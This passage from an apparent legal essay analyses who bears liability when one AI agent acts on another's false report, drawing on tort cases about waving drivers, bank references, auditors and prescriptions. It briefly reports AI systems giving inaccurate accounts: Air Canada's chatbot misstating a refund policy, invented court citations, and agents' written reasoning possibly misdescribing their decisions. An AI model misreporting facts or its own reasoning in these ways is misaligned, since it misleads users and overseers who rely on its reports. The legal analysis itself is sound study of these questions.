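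The court in *Gilmer* admitted that some of the usual tests supported holding the waving driver liable, since the harm was foreseeable and closely connected to the wave. It also acknowledged that American states are split. According to Wickert's *Punishing Common Courtesy* (2014), most states accept that a signal can be negligent, as Indiana's courts did in *Key v. Hamilton*. Canadian courts also almost never hold the waving driver liable, according to Mondaq's *Right-Of-Way* (2020). In the one exception, the court put 40% of the blame on a driver who was not a party to the case.

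These decisions support the relying-side view, but much of their reasoning depends on a wave being vague and the person waving often having the worse view. "Supplier verified," by contrast, is a statement of fact from a company that sells such statements. A car that reports a pedestrian behind a parked van can see the pedestrian when the receiving car cannot. The second reason in *Gilmer v. Ellington* suggests that the duty should fall on whoever is better placed to look, which in cases like these would often be the reporting side.

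### Why the last to act is well placed to prevent harm

The relying side usually knows more about what is at stake. A research agent may not know whether its answer will be used to add a supplier to a mailing list or to release a payment of £200,000. The buyer knows, and can require more evidence for the payment than for the mailing list. If the research company had to assume the most dangerous use of every answer, it would have to check every answer to that standard and charge all its customers for the extra work.

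The relying side can also get a second opinion before it acts. The purchasing agent could search the company register itself, or ask a person to telephone the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice. This is the redundancy Burgess recommends, and it is cheap compared with losing the payment. (A second research agent that reads the same fake website would add very little.)

The relying agent also takes the step that is hard to undo. A false "verified" does no damage until the purchasing agent acts on it and sends the money. *Maat* (2026), a proposal for automatic checks between AI agents, describes how an invented discount leads to an incorrect invoice because later agents treat the first agent's figure as authoritative. They build increasingly coherent work around the mistake, so the finished invoice may look sound. *Maat* therefore puts the checks at the handoff, before the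 next agent uses the figure. The receiver is an obvious candidate to run such a check, though the company that connected the agents could also run it.

Finally, an injured person can usually find the relying side. In *Jura v. Row*, the jury blamed a lorry driver whom the passenger could not sue because nobody knew who the driver was, and it cleared the two people she could sue. The frequent certificate changes that NHTSA proposed for V2X would make the sender of a message similarly hard to identify.

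### Being free to refuse and being able to judge

The Downstream Principle shows that a receiver can refuse a report, but not that it can tell which reports to refuse. Current language models can have one ability without the other. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models in a supervising role repeated a planted false fact in only 2.9% of rulings when they could check it against a record, yet followed a majority of generic reviews in up to 71% of decisions.

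The best reply is that an agent that cannot judge a report should not act on it. A British Columbia judge reasoned this way in *St Denis v. Turner*, according to BC Injury Law's *Defendant Relying on "Waving" Motorists Still Found Liable For Crash*. Drivers in two lanes had waved the defendant through, and he accelerated into a third lane that he could not see properly. The judge held that the waves did not justify this and that the defendant should have waited for the traffic to clear. Both colliding drivers were liable, but the defendant bore more of the blame. By the same reasoning, a purchasing agent that cannot confirm a supplier should hold the payment and ask a person.

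That works when waiting is safe. A late payment is an inconvenience, and a driver can wait at a junction for another minute. But a robotaxi that receives a report of a pedestrian behind a van has no similarly safe way to wait, and braking may be sensible even if the report turns out to be false.

Burgess argues that an agent with no choice but to rely on a promise has "effectively promised away its own independence", and that the system as a whole has flaws by design. This is fair to a company that built its product around a single source when others were available, but harsher on one that needs a fact only one organisation holds. It makes little sense for people who never designed anything. In *Sweet v. Ringwelski*, an earlier case that the Michigan court in *Peka v. Boose* had to distinguish, a lorry driver waved a ten-year-old girl across the road and a car in the next lane hit her. The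 lorry may have blocked her view, and she thought an adult was telling her to cross. The state's Supreme Court sent her claim against the lorry driver to a jury. Even a state that expects adult drivers to look for themselves may therefore ask less of a receiver who is in no position to judge.

Lack of access is a more common problem for software. According to *Audit Without Verification* (2026), when AI agents belong to different organisations, the material available for tracing a fault is usually the reports the agents filed, which can mix conclusions with observations, and rarely a full record of what each agent did. A buyer who reads "verified" in such a report cannot see whether the research agent opened the register.

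English law can excuse a receiver like this from checking what it is given. The Law Gazette's *Blood disorders* reports *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust*, a 2009 Court of Appeal decision about two parents who carried a gene for an inherited blood disorder. A hospital sent a sample from the pregnancy to an independent laboratory, which grew foetal cells from it and returned them for testing. The laboratory had doubts about the sample but did not mention them. The test came back negative, but the baby was born with the disorder. The trial judge held the laboratory two-thirds liable and the hospital one-third, because the hospital should have asked whether the sample was reliable. The Court of Appeal put the whole loss on the laboratory, because both sides clearly understood that the hospital could treat a sample as satisfactory unless the laboratory warned it otherwise. The court also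 restated a general rule that someone who gives work to an apparently competent contractor need not check it.

This is the most awkward case for the relying-side view. The hospital took the last step, the stakes were very high and a single question might have exposed the problem, yet it paid nothing. Lord Sumption later approved the result in *Woodland* because the hospital was not treating the patient and she was not in its care. A defender of the view can answer that the hospital had done its checking in advance, by choosing a specialist and settling what silence would mean, while a purchasing agent that accepts the word "verified" from an unknown agent has done neither. That is a good answer, but a defender who gives it must accept that a receiver can sometimes earn the right to rely without checking each report.

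Making the relying side's duty non-delegable need not let careless reporters escape responsibility. Lord Blackburn, whom Lord Sumption quotes in *Woodland*, explained in the 1880s that the holder of such a duty could agree with a contractor that the contractor would cover the loss. The injured person gets paid by the party they can find, and the two companies argue between themselves over who bears the loss. Burgess would add that clients can leave a provider that lets them down, which gives reporters a commercial reason to be careful.

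Under the *Gilmer v. Ellington* approach, by contrast, a court that finds no duty frees the signalling driver from any liability to the injured person. Contracts cannot fill that gap between strangers, such as a taxi's operator and the owner of a passing car whose false message makes the taxi brake. Unless the taxi's operator or the injured person has some other claim against the sender, an owner who ignores a fault alert pays nothing and has little reason to repair the fault.

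## The case for holding the reporting side responsible

The main reason to hold the reporting side liable is that the relying agent often cannot tell that a report is false, while the side that made it could easily have found out. Courts already impose this liability through the tort of negligent misrepresentation, which they developed for careless statements by bankers, auditors and surveyors, who supply information that other people act on. Companies that sell answers to other companies' AI agents provide much the same service.

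### A bank reference "without responsibility"

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), which Lord Wilson summarises in the UK Supreme Court's *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018). An advertising agency asked its own bank to find out whether a company was financially sound. The company's bank replied with a false reference, marked "without responsibility". The agency relied on it and lost money.

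The agency also lost its case because of those two words, but the judges held that without them the company's bank would have owed the agency a duty of care, even though the two had no contract. The duty arises when a speaker assumes responsibility for a statement towards the person who relies on it. Speakers rarely announce this, so courts can infer it from the circumstances. *Banker’s Liability for Negligent Reference* quotes Lord Devlin's explanation that a speaker can accept responsibility generally, as a solicitor does towards a client, or for one transaction. A buyer who subscribes to a verification service would resemble the solicitor's client, but a buyer whose agent sends a single query would have to show that the research company accepted responsibility for that answer.

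A speaker who has a contract with one person can also owe a duty to someone else who relies on the report. In *Smith v Eric S Bush*, house buyers relied on a survey that the surveyor had prepared for their mortgage lender. The House of Lords found that the surveyor owed the buyers a duty, even though it would have been artificial to ask whether the surveyor had volunteered to be responsible to them. An orchestrator that buys a report from a research company and hands it to a purchasing agent is in a similar position to the lender. The person the agent buys for would have a good argument that the research company owed them a duty if the company knew where its reports went. However, the UK Supreme Court warned in *Steel* that judges should extend this kind of liability cautiously, by analogy with decided cases.

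### What the buyer would have to prove

American courts often start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the country's tort law. Its section 552 covers careless information that causes financial loss. *Economic Harm*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, reprints the text, which has six main requirements. In the purchasing example, they would work like this:

- **Business setting.** The defendant must have supplied the information in the course of its business, or in a transaction in which it had a financial interest. The research company charges for its answers, so the buyer can easily show this.
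- **False information meant to guide others in business.** The buyer must show what "supplier verified" meant and that it was untrue. If the word meant only that a company of that name was on the register, and one was, the claim fails here.
- **Lack of reasonable care.** The carelessness can lie in obtaining the information or in communicating it. An agent that never opened the register fails in the first way. An agent that opened it, found two companies with similar names and reported "verified" without saying so fails in the second.
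- **Justifiable reliance.** The purchasing agent must have acted on the report, and it must have been reasonable to do so.
- **Resulting loss.** The buyer must show that the report led to the payment and that it lost the money as a result.
- **A claimant and a transaction within the intended range.** The research company must have meant to guide this buyer, or a limited group that includes it, in this kind of transaction, or known that its customer meant to use the report that way.

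Under a comment on the section, how much care is enough depends on the use the speaker knows about, weighed against how likely and how large a loss would be if the information were wrong. A research company that knows its answer will release £200,000 must therefore take more care than one that thinks the buyer is updating a mailing list. This removes much of the worry that reporters would have to prepare for the most dangerous use of every answer, because they are responsible only for the uses they knew about.

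### Why courts limit who can sue

The last requirement causes the most trouble, because a report is easy to copy. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), auditors approved accounts that showed a net worth of $1 million for a company that was insolvent, and supplied 32 numbered copies of their opinion. A lender the auditors had never been told about relied on the opinion and lent the company $165,000. Chief Judge Cardozo of New York's highest court refused to make the auditors pay for mere carelessness. He wrote that one slip might expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

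Nine years earlier, the same court had allowed a claim in *Glanzer v. Shepherd*. A seller of beans had asked the operator of a public scale to certify their weight to the buyer, and the certificate was wrong. The operator knew who would rely on the certificate and why, because the certificate's whole purpose was to inform the buyer.

American states have since adopted three main tests for who can sue, which the Supreme Court of California compared in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). All three would let the buyer sue if its agent had asked the research company directly, but they differ on whether people with a less direct connection to the company could sue.

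| Test | Who can sue | A stranger who finds the report in a shared database |
|---|---|---|
| New York's "near privity" test | A known party relying for a known purpose, if the reporter's own conduct links it to that party | No |
| Section 552 | A member of a limited group the reporter meant to guide, or knew its customer meant to guide, in a known kind of transaction | Usually no |
| Foreseeability | Anyone whose reliance the reporter could reasonably foresee | Probably yes |

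*Bily* concerned investors who lost money when Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers, went bankrupt. A jury had awarded them about $4.3 million against the company's auditor. The Supreme Court of California reversed the award, rejected the foreseeability test and adopted section 552. It reasoned that the auditor has little control over the accounts or who sees its opinion, because the company being audited writes the accounts and distributes the opinion. It also reasoned that investors can protect themselves by commissioning their own investigation or bargaining for better terms. The court doubted that more liability would make audits much more accurate, and thought that auditors might stop working for young industries where many companies fail.

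These reasons apply unevenly to AI agents. The court distinguished an audit, which involves judgement at every stage, from the weight of a load of beans, which anyone can check against a fixed standard. A report that a company is on the register is close to the weight of the beans, while a report that the company is a good credit risk is close to an audit. The research company also chooses its sources and writes the report, so it has more control over the content than an auditor has over a client's accounts. The case for liability is strongest when the report gives a narrow factual answer to a question that someone asked.

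The Restatement's examples show the limits of liability under section 552. If a client tells an accountant that it wants a $50,000 loan from an unnamed bank, the accountant owes a duty to whichever bank lends the money. If the client names one bank but takes the audit to another without telling the accountant, the second bank has no claim. A bank also has no claim if it was expected to lend $50,000 but instead bought a $250,000 stake in the client. By the same logic, a buyer that has a check done for a £2,000 invoice could not safely rely on it to buy the supplier's whole business.

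A research company that deliberately removed the stated purpose from incoming queries would risk liability, even though Section 552 seems to reward companies that avoid finding out how customers use their reports. An investor called Nycal argued that the rule has this effect in a 1998 Massachusetts case. Nycal had paid $34 million in cash and shares for control of a company that later went bankrupt, and the company's auditors had learned of the deal only a few days before it closed. Nycal lost, but the court said the rule would not protect an accountant's "wilful ignorance".

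A customer that conceals its identity has a harder time holding the reporting side responsible. In the UK Supreme Court's *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018), a casino wanted a credit reference for a gambler but did not want his bank to know why, so it had an associated company, Burlington, ask instead. The bank replied that the man was good for £1.6 million a week, although he had no account there yet. The casino lost £802,940. The bank had no reasonable basis for the reference, but it owed a duty only to Burlington, because it had no reason to think that Burlington was asking for anyone else.

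An orchestrator that forwards questions without saying whom they are for could put its customers in the same position as the casino. It can easily avoid this by including the operator's name, the purpose and the sum at stake in each query. A research company that answers after receiving those details would find it hard to claim later that it didn't know about the buyer.

### When relying is unreasonable

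*Steel* shows how a careless speaker can escape liability altogether. A Scottish solicitor acted for a borrower that was selling one of its three properties. The evening before the sale, she emailed the lender, wrongly stating that her client was repaying the whole loan, and attached documents that would release the lender's security over all three properties. The next morning, the manager with authority to approve the release passed her email on a minute after receiving it, without checking the file. The lender gave up its security and eventually lost almost £370,000.

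The court accepted that the solicitor had been grossly careless, but held that she owed the lender no duty. The lender knew the terms of its own agreement and could have looked them up at once. The lender was therefore unreasonable to rely on her description, and she was reasonable in not expecting it to. The purchasing agent would face the same problem if the buyer's own records showed that the supplier was fake and the agent never looked at them.

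*Steel* concerned a fact wholly within the lender's own knowledge, whereas the buyer has paid the research company to look up something the buyer does not know. If the buyer had to repeat every search, the service would be worthless. So even though software can query a public register in a second, the research company should not be able to use *Steel* to argue that it is always unreasonable to accept someone else's word for what the register says.

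The speaker's expectations matter too. The solicitor had generally expected the lender to check her requests. A company that advertises its answers as ready for automated payment systems has told its customers that they need no further check, so it must expect some of them to believe it. Lord Oliver said in *Caparo v Dickman*, an earlier case about auditors, that a speaker is usually liable only if it knew the recipient would act without checking for itself. Selling answers directly to machines may make that knowledge easier to prove.

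### When someone gets hurt

The child in the altered Austin case could not use section 552, because it covers only financial loss. Section 311 of the Restatement covers careless information that causes physical harm. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania drew this distinction in a 2024 case against a business called Auto Max. Both sides had argued about the rule for financial loss, but the judge applied section 311 because the claimant said the false information had put him at risk of physical injury.

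Section 311 is wider in ways that matter for agents, since the speaker need not be in business or be paid. In *Garcia v. Superior Court* (1990), a parole officer allegedly told a woman that a parolee who had threatened to kill her was "not going to come looking" for her. The parolee later kidnapped and shot her. The Supreme Court of California held that the officer had no general duty to volunteer information about the parolee, but that once he chose to speak about her safety, he had to take reasonable care. Her children still had to amend their claim, because they had not alleged that she believed him.

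A reporting party can also be responsible to someone who never received its report. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), four school districts had allegedly written glowing references for a former employee while knowing of complaints about sexual misconduct. Another district hired him as a vice-principal, and a 13-year-old pupil, who had never seen the references, said that he assaulted her. The Supreme Court of California held that the writers owed third persons a duty not to misrepresent the facts if doing so created a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury.

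The contractor that wrongly answers "No" to a question about a school bus is in a similar position to the districts. It can tell from the question that a vehicle may be about to pass children. It would matter little that the child never knew about the exchange.

Section 311 still requires the recipient's reliance to be reasonable. The contractor could argue that the robotaxi should have relied on its own cameras instead of the answer. If a court agreed, the child would lose this claim because of someone else's unreasonable reliance, though the claim against the robotaxi company would become stronger. In *Garcia*, according to Chief Justice Lucas, the dissenting judges thought that people physically injured by a careless statement could bring an ordinary negligence claim without proving reasonable reliance. Lucas thought they had misread the earlier law. The dissenters' approach suits bystanders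 better, since a child at a bus stop has no control over what a robotaxi relies on.

Section 311 could also apply to a car that broadcasts its position. Nobody pays for the message, but its purpose is to prevent crashes, so the sender should realise that other people's safety depends on it. An owner who has ignored a fault alert for months has arguably failed to take care that the message is accurate. Cardozo's worry about an indeterminate class is weaker here because a V2X message reaches vehicles within a few hundred metres and is out of date almost immediately, whereas an auditor's opinion can circulate for years.

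The law treats widespread financial loss differently from physical harm. *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract* (2011) discusses a search engine that put the wrong date on a news story, which people acted on without checking. The paper concludes that nobody was legally liable for their losses, even though people had been careless, and that similar carelessness causing physical harm on the same scale would have led to mass litigation. An AI agent that posts a false market report for any other agent to read would probably be protected from liability in the same way.

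### Charts, mushrooms and defective information

An injured person may be able to avoid having to prove carelessness by arguing that the information was a defective product. This worked in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), which arose from an airliner's crash on its approach to Las Vegas. The pilots had a Jeppesen chart that showed the approach from above and from the side. The two drawings appeared to use the same scale but did not. The words and figures on the chart were correct, yet the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed that the chart was defective because the drawings were misleading.

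Ten years later, the same court refused to extend this reasoning to a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had judged safe using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The court held that product liability covers physical objects, not the ideas in a book, and worried that strict liability would discourage people from publishing. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, since people use both mechanically as technical tools, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested that software that failed to do its job might count as a product.

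A V2X position message looks much more like the chart. The receiving car feeds the numbers straight into its braking software and makes no use of the sender's ideas. The message could also have a defect like Jeppesen's, such as a distance in feet in a field where every other sender uses metres. A research agent's ten-page assessment of a supplier is closer to the book, while a one-word "verified" that triggers a payment is somewhere in between. How the recipient uses the information may therefore matter more than whether it arrives on paper or by radio.

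A reporter that accurately passes on someone else's mistake may be liable too. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit held that Jeppesen could be strictly liable for a chart based on a faulty government landing procedure, because the company had turned the government's data into its own product. An agent that repackages an official database could face the same argument.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that existing tort law needs only targeted changes to handle AI, because AI is similar enough to traditional products. One of his proposals is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. If a classifier mistook school buses for delivery vans because its training data contained too few buses, the injured person could point to the data instead of proving that an engineer had been careless. This would do little for the buyer who paid a fake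 supplier, because American product liability generally does not cover purely financial loss. The EU's new product liability rules would not compensate the buyer's business for such a loss either.

### When the recipient is a machine

Courts developed these rules for people who read a statement, believed it and acted on it. A research company might argue that a purchasing agent has no beliefs, so nobody was misled.

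An English judge rejected a similar argument in *Renault UK v FleetPro* (2007). Renault gave discounts to members of the British Airline Pilots Association and their immediate families. According to SCL's *Lying to the Computer* (2007), the company FleetPro took the orders, which then went into Renault's computer system, and 217 cars were sold under the scheme in ten months, far more than Renault expected. Renault sued for deceit, which means knowingly making a false statement to get someone to act on it. Out-Law's *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* reports that the judge accepted that a person can deceive a machine. Renault still recovered nothing, because it had made a profit on the cars and, as the law professor Tettenborn explains, had not shown that it would otherwise have sold them at a higher price.

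The judge saw no objection in principle to finding that a machine had been lied to, if the company had set it up to handle a transaction one way when given the false information and another way when given the truth. An order system that gives a discount for a certain code works this way. If a machine can be lied to, there is little reason to treat a careless mistake differently.

A language-model agent fits the description less well. Its operator may have told it only to "pay genuine suppliers promptly", without setting a fixed response to the word "verified", and it may pay on one reading of a report but not on another reading of the same report. One way to test the report's effect would be to run the agent many times with the false report and many times with a true one. If the agent paid in 97 of 100 runs with the false report and 4 of 100 with the true one, the buyer would have good evidence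 that the false report caused the payment. If the figures were 97 and 90, the research company could say that its report had made little difference.

*Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore case about trading programs, also raises the question of what a company knows when its software acts. Quoine ran the cryptocurrency exchange, and its failure to update some security credentials cut off its supply of outside market prices and led to mispriced trades. To undo them, Quoine had to show that B2C2, whose program had made the trades, knew of the mistake. The majority looked to the programmer's state of mind, found no such knowledge, and held Quoine to the trades. The dissenting judge looked instead to a reasonable trader, who he thought would have concluded that the trades could only be the result of a serious and unintended system failure.

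A dispute over a false report could raise the question of what each side knew. The research company commits deceit only if it knew the report was false or did not care whether it was true, and the buyer cannot claim to have relied on a report it knew was false. With a fixed program, a court can ask what the programmer had in mind, but with a language model, perhaps nobody considered the situation. IMDA's working group worried that companies in control of an agent could then avoid liability by saying it had behaved unexpectedly. An agent's written reasoning might help show what information it took into account, but the group warned that this text may not accurately describe how the agent reached its decision.

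The dissenting judge's test suits negligent misrepresentation better, because a court already has to decide whether reliance was reasonable and would not have to attribute a belief to the software. IMDA's group thought this approach would make commercial dealings less certain, since the outcome would depend on a judge's later view of what was reasonable. That uncertainty is a serious drawback when the aim is to cancel thousands of trades. It matters less for a single false report, where judges have assessed what is reasonable since *Hedley Byrne*.

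So far, most disputes about AI statements have involved people who relied on them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why the customer should have had to check one part of the airline's website against another. A tribunal might expect a purchasing agent to make that check, since it can read a whole website in seconds and notice contradictions between pages.

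Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, links negligent misrepresentation to cases where a person carries out an AI system's recommendations, such as when lawyers filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which developers would build agents that check constraints, make clear how far their statements can be trusted, test those statements against the facts as they work, and keep records. These duties would also suit an agent that reports to other agents. A research agent that reports "found on the register today, bank details not checked" gives the next agent usable information and gives a court a clear statement to judge.

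### Would reporters stop reporting?

The school districts in *Randi W.* warned that liability would make employers stop writing references, or confirm only dates and job titles. Companies could react the same way to liability for their agents' reports. 5GAA has already noted that carmakers may not want to accept liability for extra information about their data. Roads could be more dangerous if cars did not report hidden pedestrians than if a few of their reports were wrong.

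The Supreme Court of California replied that the districts had safe alternatives. They could have disclosed all the relevant facts, or given no opinion and confirmed only basic details. Instead, they praised the man without reservation and left out what they knew, which the court treated as a misleading half-truth. The court limited the new duty to cases of physical injury or a special relationship, so most reference writers faced little risk of being sued by strangers. A research agent that reports a supplier's registration but hides a failed bank check would make the same mistake as the districts.

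Holding the sender responsible works well for companies that sell information, because they cannot earn money by staying silent. The case is weaker for a passing car, whose owner gains little from warning strangers and might stop if doing so risked liability. Lawmakers could require cars to send the information, or shield senders from liability if they maintain their equipment and disclose known faults. Either would be better than excusing every sender, including those who ignore faults.

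Disclaimers are a more serious obstacle. The bank in *Hedley Byrne* won because it had disclaimed responsibility, and a company can add a similar disclaimer to every message at no cost. IMDA's group feared that if every company in the chain did this, the risk would end up with the user, who is often the least able to understand it. It also noted that Singapore and some other countries limit disclaimers by law. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and a disclaimer for other losses must be reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush*, the court found the surveyor's disclaimer unreasonable.

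A disclaimer can also be useful information if it is specific. A purchasing agent that reads "bank details not checked" can tell what it still needs to check, and a buyer whose agent ignored those words would struggle to show reasonable reliance. A general warning attached to every answer, such as "results may contain errors", doesn't help the agent decide which answers to doubt. The purchasing agent may also never see a warning that the research company puts on a web page for human customers while its own agent sends only the word "verified". A court should give little weight to a warning that the company could have put in the message but didn't.

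## The case for dividing responsibility between them

Often both sides could have prevented the harm. The research company could have checked the company register before reporting that the supplier was verified, and the buyer could have telephoned the supplier before paying. Under comparative fault, a court assigns each party a percentage of the blame and divides the liability to match. If the buyer loses £200,000 and a court finds the research company 60% to blame and the buyer 40%, the research company pays £120,000 and the buyer bears the other £80,000.

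### The driver who got out to look

An accident near Pendleton, Indiana, in August 2008 shows how this works. Judge Vaidik described it for the Indiana Court of Appeals in *Key v. Hamilton* (2012). Jacob Key, driving a plumbing company's truck south on a four-lane road, had stopped in a queue for the traffic lights in the outer lane. He left a gap at a side street, where John Owens was waiting at a stop sign to turn left across both southbound lanes. Key's truck and the vehicles behind it blocked Owens's view of the inner lane.

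Key checked his mirrors, then got out, stood on the doorsill and looked back up the road. He saw nothing coming and waved Owens on. Owens crept forward, and a motorcycle in the inner lane hit his truck. The rider, Dewayne Hamilton, who had apparently been speeding, flew over the truck onto the road and was seriously injured.

Hamilton sued Key and Key's employers. The jury put Hamilton's losses at $2.2 million and assigned 50% of the fault to Owens, 45% to Key and 5% to Hamilton. Owens was not a party to the case, so the trial court ordered the defendants to pay only Key's 45%, or $990,000.

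Owens said that the wave had not changed how he pulled out, but that he would not have pulled out without it. The court treated this as enough to make the wave a cause of the crash. A purchasing agent might be in the same position. If it runs its usual checks on an invoice but would not have started the payment without the word "verified" in a report, the report still helped to cause the loss.

### Why looking first created a duty

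Key argued that he owed Hamilton no duty, as courts in California, Michigan and Ohio had held about other drivers who waved. The Indiana majority replied that someone else could owe Hamilton a duty even though Owens had a duty to give way. A police officer directing traffic at the junction would also have owed Hamilton a duty of care, even though Owens would still have had to look.

To decide whether Key had a duty of his own, the court weighed his relationship with Hamilton, whether the harm was foreseeable, and public policy. Key's inspection mattered to all three. A driver who waves from his seat signals only that he will wait. Key had checked the other lane while Owens watched, and his wave communicated the result. He could therefore foresee that Owens would rely on him and enter a lane Owens could not see. The inspection also allowed the court to limit the duty, since an ordinary courtesy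 wave would "never be sufficient to create a duty".

A research agent is like the driver who waves from the seat if it passes on a supplier's description of itself and makes clear that it has done nothing more. It is much more like Key if it reports "register checked today, supplier verified".

The jury's verdict on Key looks harsh, since he had looked twice and a duty of care does not require anyone to guarantee the outcome. The opinion barely discusses what more he should have done, because the jury had already decided that he was careless. Jurors who know that a crash happened may find it hard to believe that anyone looked properly. A company whose agent ran a sensible check and still got the answer wrong would face the same risk of being judged in hindsight.

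Judge Mathias, dissenting in *Key v. Hamilton*, thought Key owed Hamilton no duty because the two men had never seen each other and Indiana law required drivers to obey signals only from people such as police officers and flagmen. He also argued that if Owens could not delegate his duty to look, the court could not transfer part of it to Key. Like the court in *Gilmer v. Ellington*, he feared that drivers who were waved on would take less care.

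His best point was that the majority's rule gives drivers a reason not to look before waving someone on. He called Key's conduct "laudatory" and thought it far worse to wave without looking, yet under the rule only the driver who looks is exposed to a claim. A research company could respond to such a rule by checking less, or by not mentioning its checks.

Commercial pressure limits this problem, because buyers pay for checks and want to hear about them. A court can also avoid it by applying the duty to anyone who signals. New York does this, according to *Driver Who Had Right of Way But Allowed Another Driver to Turn* (Freeman, 2013). In *Dolce v Sheridan*, a New York appeal court held that a driver who chooses to signal must do so with reasonable care, and owes this duty to other motorists as well as to the driver being waved on. Under that rule, a driver can't avoid liability by failing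 to look. The rule suits companies that sell reports, but it is demanding for a driver who only meant to give way.

The trial judge in *Key v. Hamilton* had also read the jury section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It applies when someone provides a service to another person and should recognise that a third person needs it for protection. If the provider is careless, the third person can sue for physical harm that happens because the recipient or the third person relied on the service. The appeal court did not decide whether a wave counts as a service. The altered Austin case fits the section better, because the contractor sells a service that identifies school buses, and children's safety depends on correct answers.

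### The illegible prescription

Doctors and pharmacists give each other information that patients cannot check. *Importance of legible prescriptions* (Mullan, 1989) describes an English case in which both made mistakes. Dr Stuart Miller prescribed Mr Prendergast the antibiotic Amoxil for a chest infection. The pharmacist, Peter Kozary, misread "Amoxil" as "Daonil", a diabetes drug that lowers blood sugar. Mr Prendergast was not diabetic, and the Daonil caused permanent brain damage.

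The trial judge held that a doctor must write clearly enough to allow for mistakes by a busy pharmacist who might be distracted. He put 75% of the responsibility on Kozary, the pharmacist, and 25% on Dr Miller. According to *Illegible prescriptions* (Magrath, 1988), this was apparently the first time a patient in such a case had successfully sued the doctor as well as the pharmacist.

Dr Miller appealed. His lawyers listed the warning signs that Kozary had missed:

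- The strength on the prescription was right for Amoxil but wrong for Daonil.
- The patient was to take the tablets three times a day, but people usually took Daonil once a day.
- The course lasted only seven days, which was unlikely for a diabetes drug.
- The other items were well-known asthma treatments, and doctors rarely prescribed for both conditions on one form.
- Diabetes drugs were free on the National Health Service, but Mr Prendergast had not claimed free treatment.

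The lawyers argued that any of this should have made Kozary contact the doctor, and that his failure to do so broke the chain of causation between the handwriting and the injury. Pharmacists were already obliged to check if they were unsure what a prescriber meant, as Kenneth Clarke, a government minister, had told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1984).

In *Prendergast v Sam & Dee Ltd* (1989), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the negligence of the pharmacist, Kozary, released Dr Miller from liability. Mullan reports that the judges gave two reasons. Dr Miller could not use Kozary's negligence to excuse his own, and the warning signs did not make Kozary's mistake unforeseeable. Kozary's negligence therefore affected only how much Dr Miller had to pay.

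A false report can also pass through several people, as in *Horton v Evans & Anor* (2006). Cathy Horton had taken 0.5 mg of a steroid every day for years when her doctor mistakenly prescribed 4 mg tablets. A Lloyds pharmacist saw on his computer that the branch's seven earlier prescriptions for her had all been for 0.5 mg tablets, but 4 mg was within the drug's usual range, so he filled the prescription, using 2 mg tablets because he had no 4 mg ones. A few weeks later, a doctor in the United States worked out from the bottle's label, and apparently from something Horton told him, that she took 4 mg a day, and gave her a repeat prescription. She took the 4 mg tablets for almost three months, until her health collapsed.

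The judge held that the pharmacist should have questioned the prescription, as his company's manual required. The American doctor had not been shown to be careless, because a doctor who was asked for a repeat prescription could rely on the doctor who had started the treatment. The American doctor's prescription did not break the chain of causation, since the pharmacist should have foreseen that another doctor might read the label.

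Both men accepted the same wrong dose, but the pharmacist had seven earlier prescriptions on his screen that pointed to a mistake. The same test would work for two purchasing agents that receive the same false bank details. An agent that can see years of payments to a different account has much less excuse than one dealing with a new supplier. The case also shows that a party in the middle can be at fault for relying on the report it receives and liable for the one it passes on.

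### When a missed check frees the reporter

A superseding cause is a later event that releases an earlier wrongdoer from liability. Section 452 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts sets out when someone else's failure to prevent the harm counts as one. The South Dakota Supreme Court quoted and applied that section in *Braun v. New Hope Township* (2002).

The general rule is that such a failure does not release the person who created the danger. This makes sense because a missed check adds no new danger. If the research company carelessly reports that a fake supplier is genuine and the buyer fails to telephone, the buyer has only failed to prevent a loss that began with the company's report.

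The exception applies when the duty to prevent the harm has moved to someone else, through the passage of time or for another reason. In the Restatement's example, a workman forgets to put barriers around a trench in a road. He remembers on his way home and goes back, but his foreman promises to do it and sends him home. The foreman forgets too, and a driver is injured, but the workman is not liable.

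In *Braun*, a township put up a "road closed" sign because floodwater had washed out the road. A farm worker pulled the sign out to get a wide machine past and broke its post, so he and the farmer could only prop it against some rocks. The township found out and put the sign back, but at the side of the road instead of in the middle. About three weeks later, Larry Braun missed the sign, drove into the washout and was badly hurt. The court released the farmer and the worker's employer from liability because the township had a legal duty to guard the road, had taken over the job, and had left the sign in its new place for three weeks. Justice Sabers dissented because he thought three weeks was too short to settle the matter and wanted a jury to decide.

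The foreman and the township both knew about the danger and took charge of it. Kozary did neither, because he never realised he had misread the word. So the duty would probably move to the buyer if the research company discovered its mistake and rang the buyer's finance manager, and the manager promised to stop the payment. It would not move just because the buyer could have discovered the mistake.

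A contract term requiring the research company's customers to verify every result falls between these cases. Under the Restatement, an agreement can shift responsibility, but here nobody has noticed a particular danger, and the company may know that most customers pay automatically.

The later Restatement (Third) goes further towards keeping the first wrongdoer liable. In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) explain that the Restatement gives no special treatment to a careless person who only created the opportunity for someone else's wrong. They think this is a mistake because it treats a problem judges have long struggled with as if it did not exist. A company that makes false reports would have fewer ways to escape liability completely, and more cases would depend on what percentage of the responsibility each party bears.

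### If one side cannot pay

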